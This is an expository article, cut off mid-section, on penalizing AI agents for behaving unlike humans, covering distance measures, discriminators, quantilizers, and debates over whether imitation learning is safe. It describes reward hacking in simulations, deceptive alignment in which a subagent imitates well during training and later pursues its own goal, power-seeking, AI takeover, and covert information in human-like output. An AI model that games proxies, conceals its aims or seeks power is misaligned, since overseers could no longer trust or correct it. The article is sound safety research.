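# Indistinguishability from human behavior as a safety regularizer

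## What it means to penalize non-human behavior

A human-likeness penalty is a part of an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score as its behavior becomes easier to distinguish from human behavior. AI safety researchers study it as a safeguard against badly specified goals. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a simpler score, and an agent that maximizes this score hard enough tends to find strategies nobody wanted. No person would use many of these strategies, so the penalty lowers the score they earn. The penalty is a regularizer, the machine learning term for a part of the objective that discourages extreme solutions.

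*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates the problem with a traffic simulation. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard formula for human driving, while a learning program controls the autonomous cars that need to merge from an on-ramp. The program is meant to shorten commutes, but its reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learn to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to brake for merging cars, so the average speed rises even though the cars on the ramp never reach the highway.

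An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed, usually with some element of chance. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Average speed is a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates what the designers want. Blocking the ramp is reward hacking because it raises the proxy but works against the designers' real aim.

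Speed was a reasonable proxy because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive the way people do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) confirmed this in the same kind of simulation. The correlation breaks down once a car does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on an on-ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is typical. Designers choose a proxy with some range of behavior in mind, and nothing ensures that it tracks the real aim outside that range. That is the main argument for keeping an agent near human behavior, and it requires only that the proxy be reliable for the ways people usually act, even if they don't act especially well.

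### The objective

With a human-likeness penalty, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected proxy reward of π − λ × distance(π, h)

Here h is the reference policy, which the agent has to stay close to, and λ is a number the designers choose. At λ = 0, the reference has no influence and the cars block the ramp. As λ grows, the best policy moves toward h.

How designers measure a policy's distance from human behavior depends on what access they have to that behavior, and often they have only recordings. They can then train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of behavior came from the human reference, and subtract more reward when that probability is lower. Laidlaw and colleagues use such a discriminator and keep retraining it as the policy changes.

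Language models allow a more direct calculation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model fine-tuned on example answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is also a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents its score as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a spurious feature that the raters' choices happened to favor. Optimizing the score rewards both, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Both language models assign an exact probability to every answer, so developers can estimate the distance between them using answers from the model being trained,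 without a discriminator.

Game-playing programs can apply the penalty while choosing a move. A network trained on records of human games predicts how likely a person is to play each legal move. The program searches ahead and weighs how well each move turns out against how far its choice departs from that prediction. Because the penalty is applied during play, its weight, λ, can be changed without retraining.

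### Measuring the distance

Suppose that a human driver at the end of the ramp merges 99 times in 100 and stops once in 100, and that the agent does each half of the time. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented.)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. Here the event is stopping, and the distance is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. With more than two actions, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all actions.

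The KL divergence is the average evidence, per sample of the agent's behavior, that the sample came from the agent and not from the reference:

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / h(a) )

The agent is 50 times as likely as the human to stop, which contributes ln 50, or 3.91. It is about half as likely to merge, which contributes −0.68. The penalty in RLHF averages over the agent's actions, which gives 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If one averages over the human's actions instead, the same two policies are only 0.64 nats apart.

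The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm, and subtracts one:

χ²(π‖h) = Σ π(a)² / h(a) − 1

In the example it is about 24.3. The three measures part ways when the human stops less often and the agent's behavior stays the same:

| How often the human stops | TV | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 24.3 | 74.5% |
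| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.50 | 3.91 | 2,499 | 75.0% |
| never | 0.50 | infinite | infinite | 75.0% |

As an action goes from unusual among humans to unheard of, total variation distance hardly changes, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the action's rarity, and chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to that rarity. A designer who worries mostly about things no human would ever do therefore has reason to prefer the chi-squared penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue for it on roughly these grounds.

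The last column of the table comes from a simple link between distances and discriminators. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the training of a generator against a discriminator, includes a proof of what an ideal discriminator outputs. In the form that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives, with the human as the source of real data, the output is

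D(a) = h(a) / ( h(a) + π(a) )

The ideal discriminator's output D is 0.99/1.49, or 0.66, for a car that merges and 0.01/0.51, or 0.02, for a car that stops. When the two policies are identical, D is always one half. Since (1 − D)/D equals π/h, the ratio in both the KL and chi-squared formulas, an ideal discriminator contains everything needed to compute the other distances.

If human and agent are equally likely to have produced a sample, the best guess is whichever source gives it the higher probability, and the accuracy of that guess is ½ Σ max(h, π). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, so the accuracy equals (1 + TV)/2. In the first row of the table, that is (1 + 0.49)/2, or 74.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

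No real classifier can beat this figure, but many fall short of it, so a discriminator that fails to tell agent from human may just be a poor one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a question-answering system that learns by fooling a discriminator. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the system learns to produce grammatical answers that may not be correct.

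The measured difference between an agent and a human also depends on what counts as one sample. A human driver waiting on a ramp might have a 90% chance in each second of waiting one second more, while an agent has a 99% chance. Over one second, the total variation distance is 0.09, and the best discriminator is right 54.5% of the time. But the human waits ten seconds on average and the agent waits a hundred. An agent can stay close to the human in every choice and still spend its time in situations the human rarely reaches, so some researchers compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there over time, usually with less weight on later steps.

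### A brake on another goal

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behavior and gives it no separate goal. The general objective becomes imitation when λ is very large. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained policies this way against a discriminator, without a task reward. Their "experts" were policies they had trained by reinforcement learning, but the method works with any demonstrator, human or not.

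A human-likeness penalty in the ordinary sense limits how far an agent departs from human behavior while pursuing some other goal. If the agent's occupancy measure matched the human's exactly, it would earn exactly what the human earns under any reward, and the proxy would have added nothing. Every useful setting of λ therefore leaves the agent at least somewhat distinguishable from the human. How distinguishable depends heavily on λ. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each human probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the human stops once in 100 times and stopping earns one unit more proxy reward than merging. At λ = 1 the agent stops 2.7% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it stops 99.6% of the time, almost as often as it would with no penalty.

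People also differ in what they hope the penalty will prevent. Reward hacking is the easiest case to study, because hacks turn up often in simulators and researchers can count them. The penalty protects only against hacks that people don't use. Where people game the same score themselves, hacking is human-like, so the penalty doesn't apply.

Catastrophic actions are a separate case because even one may cause disaster. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the basic argument in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on Arbital. A human overseer is very unlikely to do anything with catastrophic consequences, so an evaluator that can recognize such consequences could treat them as evidence that an AI made the decision. An AI whose only incentive is to pass for the human then has reason to avoid them. This argument requires an evaluator that can foresee the catastrophe. Distance measures that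 average over behavior also give rare catastrophic actions little weight, because an action that the agent takes once in a million decisions adds at most a millionth to the total variation distance.

The most ambitious hope is to guard against hidden aims, where an agent behaves well for now while pursuing something else. But the distances above all compare behavior, so an agent that acts exactly as a human would for as long as anyone is measuring has a distance of zero, whatever its aims. One can still argue that training on human behavior is unlikely to produce such an agent, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the argument from deceptive alignment, along with several others, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. However, they consider pure imitation. An agent penalized for non-human behavior also pursues a reward, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

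### Which human?

The penalty for non-human behavior depends on which humans the reference policy is fitted to. If one driver in a thousand would block a ramp out of spite, a policy fitted to the whole population gives blocking a probability of 0.001, and an agent that always blocks incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per decision. If the reference is a single careful driver who would never block the ramp, the penalty is infinite. A well-chosen individual is a safer reference than a population, which includes its worst members, but one person supplies less data, and the agent is also penalized for every good idea that person wouldn't have had.

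What counts as human behavior depends as much on the human's role as on who the human is. Drivers don't stop indefinitely on ramps, but highway engineers do hold cars there briefly with traffic lights called ramp meters. An agent that controls many cars at once is arguably more like the engineer than the driver. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggests making the comparison concrete by having the user operate the AI by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the machine's.

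The reference behavior also depends on how much time and which tools the human has. Taylor and colleagues state the target as what "a trusted human would have done, given some time to think about it", which is very different from a record of what people do in a hurry. Christiano would let the human use AI tools while producing the training data, and in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a third Arbital post, he argues that the resulting performance could far exceed unaided human ability. This loosens the limit on capability but also weakens the safety argument, because the more of the reference behavior comes from AI tools, the less we can infer about it from knowing what people are like.

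In practice, the reference is usually cruder than this. In the traffic simulation, it is a policy based on a formula for human driving. In RLHF, it is a language model, which resembles people only as much as its training made it.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano's posts are the main early source. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which Taylor and colleagues date to September 19, 2015, Christiano presents his scheme as an elaboration of generative adversarial networks and the apprenticeship learning that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Abbeel and Ng's method already based the learner's reward on a classifier that separates the learner from the demonstrator. In discussing it, Christiano comes close to the modern penalty with the example of a video-game agent that should play as well as possible "without doing anything a human wouldn't". However, Christiano's *Against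 mimicry* calls the plain version of copying a user seriously flawed.

The 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists robust human imitation and mild optimization as separate problems among its eight. The imitation problem is to find a measurable objective on which a system scores better the better it imitates a person. Mild optimization means getting a system to pursue its goal without trying harder than it needs to. Nobody knew how to measure optimization, so it was unclear what a regularizer should penalize. The most promising lead Taylor and colleagues described was the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of some reference set of actions. Its main difficulty was choosing a reference set in which a random action is safe and the top one percent are good enough to do the job. Human behavior is an obvious candidate, and penalizing distance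 from it doesn't require a measure of optimization.

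## What closeness to human behavior guarantees, and what it costs

Suppose the designers know the human policy h exactly, rather than estimating it with a learned model that may have errors. Let ε be the probability that a human's next decision is catastrophic. The agent's policy π is close but not identical to h, so its probability of catastrophe may be higher than ε. How much higher depends on which measure of distance between π and h the designers limit.

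### Limits on a rare event

If the agent's behavior is at total variation distance δ from human behavior, its probability of catastrophe is at most ε + δ, by the definition of that distance. An agent reaches this limit by shifting probability δ from harmless actions to the catastrophic one.

The designers could instead cap the density ratio π(a)/h(a), which is the agent's probability of taking action a divided by a human's. If the ratio never exceeds 1/q, for some q between 0 and 1, each catastrophic action is at most 1/q times as likely as it is for a human, so the total probability of catastrophic actions is at most ε/q. The cap also rules out any action that humans never take.

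The chi-squared limit takes one more step. Averaged over human actions, the density ratio is 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence. Write C for the catastrophe. The agent's extra probability of catastrophe, π(C) − ε, equals the covariance between the density ratio and a variable that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. That variable has variance ε(1 − ε), and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So

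π(C) ≤ ε + √( χ² · ε(1 − ε) )

For KL divergence, sort everything the agent might do into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Sorting throws away detail that could help tell the policies apart, so it can't raise the divergence. If p is the agent's probability of catastrophe, then

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) ) ≤ KL(π‖h)

The largest possible p has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute numerically and never exceeds (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε). This bound depends on the event's rarity among humans only through a logarithm. With a KL of 4.6 nats, a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million probability under human behavior can reach a probability of about 0.38. If it is a thousand times rarer among humans, it can still reach 0.25.

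### Detectability and danger

A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of human behavior (q = 0.01) takes each of those actions 100 times as often as a human does and never takes any others. Its KL divergence from human behavior is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Its total variation distance is 0.99, because it omits 99% of what a human does, and the best discriminator can tell it from a human 99.5% of the time after seeing a single action. Yet if ε is one in a million, its probability of catastrophe is at most 0.0001.

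Now compare two policies that behave exactly like a human except that they cause the catastrophe more often:

| Policy | KL (nats) | TV | Best discriminator's accuracy | Chi-squared | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 99 | at most 0.0001 |
| Human, but catastrophe 38% of the time | 4.6 | 0.38 | 69% | about 145,000 | 0.38 |
| Human, but catastrophe 1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 100 | 0.01 |

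The policy that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time is almost impossible to tell from the human by a single action, yet it is ten thousand times as dangerous as the human and at least a hundred times as dangerous as the quantilizer. A penalty proportional to total variation distance would be 99 times as large for the quantilizer as for this policy. The first clear sign that the policy isn't human would be the catastrophe, which would take a hundred decisions to occur, on average.

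How easily an agent can be told apart from a human is different from how dangerous it is. A discriminator's accuracy depends on differences across all of the agent's behavior, most of which is harmless, while danger depends on how much more often the agent does a few rare things than a human would. The quantilizer behaves very differently from a human, but it spreads the difference over many actions and makes none of them more than 100 times as likely.

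Chi-squared divergence tracks danger better than the other two averages. Its values for the 38% policy and the quantilizer differ by a factor of more than a thousand, while their KL divergences are the same. But its values for the quantilizer and the 1% policy are almost the same, because a chi-squared divergence of 99 or 100 guarantees only that the risk stays below about 1%. To guarantee the quantilizer's risk level of 0.0001 with a KL limit alone, the designers would have to limit the agent's KL divergence to about 0.00036 nats, which leaves it almost no room to improve on the human.

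These limits describe the worst policy at each distance, and an agent learns that policy only if its training pushes it toward the catastrophe. They also cover only events to which h assigns a probability. Output that matches human statistics exactly may still carry hidden information, as an example from Taylor and colleagues illustrates.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer based on human actions as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". The idea grew out of satisficing, which means accepting any plan that meets a minimum standard. A satisficer can still choose an extreme plan. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to make at least 1,234,567 paper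 clips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the goal. A quantilizer drawing on human plans would rarely come across that plan.

The guarantee is a limit on the average harm that the proxy reward misses, and it holds even when nobody knows which actions cause that harm. A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as a human, so if human actions cause an average of k in such harm, the quantilizer's actions cause at most k/q on average. If each decision by a human warehouse worker causes ten cents of unrecorded damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most ten dollars' worth per decision on average.

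Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more proxy reward under the same limit on worst-case expected cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. Suppose an adversary knows the agent's strategy and can place the hidden cost on any actions, as long as the human average stays at k. The adversary will put all of it on the action with the highest density ratio, so a strategy whose highest ratio is t has an expected cost of k × t. To keep that cost within k/q, the ratio must never exceed 1/q. Under this cap, the agent gets the most proxy reward by taking the best-scoring actions as often as the cap allows and never taking the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

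The adversary also exposes a flaw in a common way of combining reward with human-likeness. Some programs score each action by its reward minus a penalty for being unusual, then always take the highest-scoring one, which puts all the probability on a single action. When there are a huge number of options, a human would be very unlikely to choose that particular action, so its density ratio is enormous. Carey shows that with a continuous range of actions, the possible loss has no limit. The penalty can discourage odd choices, but an agent that never randomizes has no guarantee of this kind.

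Carey's guarantee also requires that the proxy never underrate an action. Humans may do some serious harm and some good that the proxy misses, and the two may nearly cancel on average. A quantilizer could then keep the harm and drop the good. If an action can be better than its proxy score by up to c, the guarantee weakens by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. If both c and the hidden harm are unbounded, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

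Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, the designer wants the Hopper, a one-legged robot, to move forward without falling but rewards it for leaning forward. In another, a car has to reach a finish line but earns reward for being far to the right, so an optimizer parks it on the right-hand hill. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy reward exploited its flaws, and quantilizers did better on the intended goal.

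Plain imitation was harder to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it on the Hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned from a limited set of recordings, so they only approximated the agent in the theorem. A smaller q also leaves fewer recordings to learn from. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games.

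### Choosing the reference and the cutoff

The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using reference distributions that are not based on human behavior. They study agents that observe a false reward in some states, like a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Their quantilizing agent finds all the states with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there.

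Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and that at least 3.2% of states have a true reward of 0.968 or more. With the threshold at 0.968, at most about one candidate in 32 is corrupt. The agent then loses no more than about 0.06 of reward per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, while a maximizer can lose nearly all of the reward. The result depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and on the agent being able to stay in any state it chooses.

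Random choice does much worse when the agent draws from the wrong set. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to a good state. The others all lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better but is worth nothing. A soft-max policy, which favors higher-scoring actions but keeps some randomness, ends up in the corrupt state almost every time. Soft-max is also the best policy under a KL penalty when the reference gives all actions equal probability. An agent that picks at random between the two states reaches the good one half of the time. The two cases differ only in whether the reference gives equal probability to each action or to each state.

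*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives another reason not to rely on randomness alone. Its example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or Pac-Man survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. Choosing an ending at random keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three, because two of the three endings require survival. The paper proves that many kinds of decision procedure, not only maximizers, tend to keep their options open for this reason, and argues that capable agents could come to seek power over people in the same way. A quantilizer's restraint therefore has to come from a reference distribution in which power-seeking is rare.

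An old objection to satisficing is that the agent might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if its reference distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. Human behavior may meet that condition, but it changes. People now hand work to AI systems every day, so a reference fitted to their current behavior would no longer give delegation such a low probability.

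Choosing q is also difficult. A designer willing to accept an average hidden harm of r can set q = k/r, but must first estimate k, which measures harms that nobody has recorded. A designer can't detect a bad choice from the proxy score. Suppose that the one-in-a-million catastrophe has the highest proxy score of any action. As q falls, the average proxy score rises, but so does the probability of the catastrophe, from 0.01% at q = 0.01 to 1% at q = 0.0001 and 100% at q = 0.000001.

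### Long tasks

Everything so far concerns a single decision. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. The main reason is that density ratios multiply across decisions. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps in a row and a human takes each one 1 time in 100, so a human completes the sequence one time in a million. If those steps score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately will take all three with certainty.

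The agent could instead quantilize once over complete plans, which keeps the probability of catastrophe at 0.0001 or less. A simple approximation is to draw 100 plans from the human distribution and carry out the best one. The chance that any of the 100 is catastrophic is at most 100ε, so the limit is the same. But evaluating complete plans takes a lot of computation, and a smaller q requires evaluating more of them. The designers could also spread the cap over the individual steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, q would be about 0.995 at each step, so the agent could discard only the worst-scoring 0.5% of human actions.

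Small differences in ordinary behavior add up too. Suppose a human turns left at half of all junctions and an agent does so at 55% of them. At one junction, the total variation distance is 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, and the best discriminator is right 52.5% of the time. After 1,000 independent junctions, the best discriminator is right about 94% of the time. KL divergence adds across steps, so it reaches 5 nats, while chi-squared divergence compounds, growing from 0.01 to about 21,000.

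This accumulation helps anyone checking the agent, because a long record reveals differences that no single choice does. It also makes a limit on each step looser as the task gets longer. The policy that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one within a hundred decisions, while a human's chance is about one in ten thousand. A limit on the whole task avoids this, but it allows very little divergence from human behavior at each step. Spread over an answer of 1,000 words, 4.6 nats is less than 0.005 nats per word.

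### The price of an unusual action

The same formulas show how staying close to human behavior limits capability. Suppose that an agent always does something that humans do with probability p. Setting the agent's probability to 1 in the two-outcome inequality shows that its KL divergence from human behavior is at least ln(1/p). If several actions would count as doing that thing, the agent achieves this minimum by choosing among them in the same proportions as humans do. A one-in-a-hundred action therefore requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, and a one-in-a-billion idea requires at least 20.7 nats whether it is brilliant or ruinous, because the minimum depends only on p.

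A recent example of the brilliant kind comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991 (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Nobody knows how likely a mathematician was to find a proof in one serious attempt. If a thousand attempts had failed (an invented number), the probability could still plausibly be one in a thousand, which corresponds to 6.9 nats, or one in a trillion, which corresponds to 27.6. A limit too tight to allow actions that rare would have prevented the models from producing the proof.

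The proof didn't need to resemble human work to be trustworthy, because a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day after the models found it. Few real-world plans can be checked that way, so designers who want to benefit from rare ideas elsewhere have to rely more on the proxy reward to tell good ideas from bad. Checking the text for human-like wording wouldn't help much either. Spread over 10,000 words, 20.7 nats is only about 0.002 nats per word, so any one sentence of a very unusual argument can look normal.

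How the agent spends its divergence depends on the penalty's weight, λ (papers on language models usually write β). In symbols, the reweighted human policy that is best under a KL penalty is

π*(a) = h(a) e^(R(a)/λ) / Z

where R(a) is the proxy reward and Z does the rescaling. To see why no policy does better, substitute this formula into the penalized objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

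In an invented example, two of the possible actions are one-in-a-billion. One is brilliant and gets a proxy reward of 10. The other is ruinous but gets 11, because the proxy doesn't account for the damage. All other actions get 0.

| λ | Ordinary actions | Brilliant action | Ruinous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.002% | 0.006% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 92.3% |

A rare action becomes about as likely as ordinary behavior when its extra reward reaches about λ ln(1/p). For the brilliant action, this happens when λ falls to about 0.48, but by then the ruinous action already dominates. When two actions are equally rare, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on λ and the difference in their proxy rewards. Changing λ raises or lowers the probability of both together, relative to ordinary behavior. If the brilliant action had the higher proxy reward, it would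 be the more likely of the two under the same penalty.

Unlike a bare limit on KL divergence, the formula caps the best policy's density ratio at e^(r/λ), where r is the difference between the highest and lowest possible proxy rewards. If r is at most 4.6λ, the cap is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and a one-in-a-million catastrophe has a probability of at most 0.0001. The policy in the earlier table that causes a catastrophe 38% of the time has the same KL divergence as that quantilizer, but it is the best policy only if the proxy reward for the catastrophe is 13.3λ higher than for everything else. Designers who can keep the proxy reward within a narrow range get a much stronger guarantee than KL divergence alone provides, but a proxy with rare, extreme errors does not stay within a narrow range.

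## Would imitating humans be safe?

The limits in the previous section weaken as an agent moves away from human behavior, so an agent that copies people ought to be the safest case. Cohen and Hutter defend that view for one outcome, in which an AI takes total control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

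The facts about humans are hard to dispute, but the argument also depends on the learner imitating them well in situations that its training data don't cover. No dataset records what people do when they discover that they could take over the world. An imitator could match ordinary human decisions almost perfectly but behave unlike any human in that situation, and its average distance from human behavior would barely change. The next section explains a theorem about Bayesian imitators that makes this worry more precise.

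Cohen and Hutter argue that anyone who predicts disaster from imitation learning should have to explain where the process goes wrong, since training pushes the imitator toward a target that is itself safe. They answer six attempts to do so, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator acquires a goal of its own and takes over the output.

### Goals inside an imitator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that a system good enough to predict people must sometimes decide what to pay attention to and think about. In his view, it would make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately, and for most goals the best first step is to gain control of humanity and its resources.

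Cohen and Hutter argue that the part that makes these decisions would model them as affecting only the computation that produces the next prediction. All its past decisions have affected only that computation. It could explain this with a small model, in which its decisions have no other effects, or with a larger one, in which it runs on a computer on Earth and its decisions could change the world. Both models describe the outside world, because predicting people requires knowledge of it. But the larger model must also specify how every possible decision would alter the Earth, which isn't needed to explain any past observation. A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore settle on the small model, in which taking over the world isn't an option.

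This works well when training scores one prediction at a time, because nothing that happens after a prediction affects its score. It doesn't carry over to an agent that also earns reward over a long task. That agent's actions change what it observes next and how much reward it earns, so its experience favors the larger model.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised another possibility, that a system trained to imitate people might learn to plan without human limits. People plan, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should discover planning when it models their decisions, but it is unlikely to recover the human process exactly. It might miss the limits on how far ahead people look and how much they want of anything. A planner without those limits could well seek control over people as a means to its ends. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument,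 the learner misses the limits because achieving something as well as possible is often a simpler idea than achieving it the way a human would. Krueger was unsure how much the problem mattered and noted that small errors in the imitation might be harmless.

The reply is that the data would contradict the hypothesis that people plan optimally. Even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like the plan of a system that first takes over the world to make sure it succeeds. The learner could suppose that people plan optimally in a few special contexts and like humans everywhere else, but this is more complicated than supposing that they always plan like humans.

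A rough calculation supports Cohen and Hutter. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the human, and the learner halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. Each recorded decision that is twice as likely under the human explanation cancels one bit, so 1,000 such decisions cancel the whole advantage, and large training sets contain far more. But the calculation assumes the learner compares complete explanations. A neural network changes gradually and might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning. A half-trained imitator could then be more dangerous than a finished one. The reply also depends on data in which the two kinds of planning lead to different actions, and on short, simple tasks they may not.

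The most discussed objection is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network could contain a subagent, a part with its own goal, that knows the network is in training. It also knows that if the network predicts badly, training will change the network's parameters, which determine its behavior. So it lets the network imitate people accurately until training ends, then pursues its own goal. On the training data, this network does as well as an honest imitator.

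Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, and they doubt that a subagent inside an imitator would come to believe any of this. To improve a prediction, it only needs to know about a computation that soon ends, so it doesn't need to picture itself persisting through training. They also argue that training would destroy the subagent. The network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only job is to approve that part's output, which they say a rock could do. Gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in whatever direction improves the predictions, would therefore repurpose the subagent's parameters.

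They concede that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built and how strongly training acts on its parameters. If small changes to the subagent's parameters never alter its approval, they don't alter the predictions either, and gradient descent doesn't change those parameters. Only side effects of training, such as the common practice of shrinking all parameters a little at each step, would then erode the subagent. Still, pure imitation doesn't reward a network for developing such a subagent, so the reply makes deceptive alignment look like an unlikely accident. The reply is much weaker for an agent with a reward, because that agent needs a part that plans, and a rock couldn't replace that part.

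Cohen and Hutter also reply to three other objections. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data so that they can insert harmful errors later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without such beings explains the same data more simply. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 an imitator that takes itself to be a character in a story about an AI takeover. They reply that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that would work, so a good imitation of a human author couldn't either. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends contains a reasoner that could seek power. They reply that a simulated plan has no effect unless something carries it out.

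### When the machine can't match the human

In his Arbital post *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that a machine's exact imitation of its user would simply and robustly rule out most catastrophes, because the machine wouldn't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. But he objects that most realistic machines can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain, and that the closest approximation may be useless.

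His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking ten seconds. It can also fail, in almost exactly the way the human does. The designers want it to stack slowly, which the human never does. The distances from the first section give the following results:

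| What the robot does | KL (nats) | TV | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.95 | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | 0.95 | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 1 | 100% |

A robot that always fails has a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, from the human policy, because the human fails one time in 20. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the human policy gives slow stacking zero probability. Under a KL penalty, the robot would therefore always fail, however much reward the designers offered for a finished stack. In practice, the reference is usually a learned model that gives every action some probability. If that model gives slow stacking a probability of one in a million, the robot will stack more often than it fails only when the reward for a finished stack exceeds about 10.8λ.

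Christiano writes that always failing also makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human. But if distinguishability is measured by how accurately the best discriminator can classify a single trial, a robot that always fails only ties with one that fails as often as the human and otherwise stacks slowly. With a total variation penalty, even a small reward for stacking would break the tie in favor of the useful robot. However, a total variation penalty barely penalizes a rare catastrophe, and a KL penalty penalizes slow stacking as heavily as parking on an on-ramp forever, since humans do neither.

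If the designers left timing out of the comparison, the robot could match the human perfectly. That works here because the designers already know the extra seven seconds are harmless. For a more complicated task, they would have to decide in advance which differences matter, which is close to the problem the human reference was supposed to solve. Christiano first suggests falling back on maximization, for example by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. He calls this sensible but would like to avoid the problems that come with maximizing a score.

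### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an Arbital post, proposes a remedy in which the human changes his behavior too. In each round, Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an AI system learning the task, both attempt it. Eva, another AI system, acts as the discriminator and guesses which of them produced each output. Arthur's only incentive is to pass for Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but in whatever way makes him look most like Arthur.

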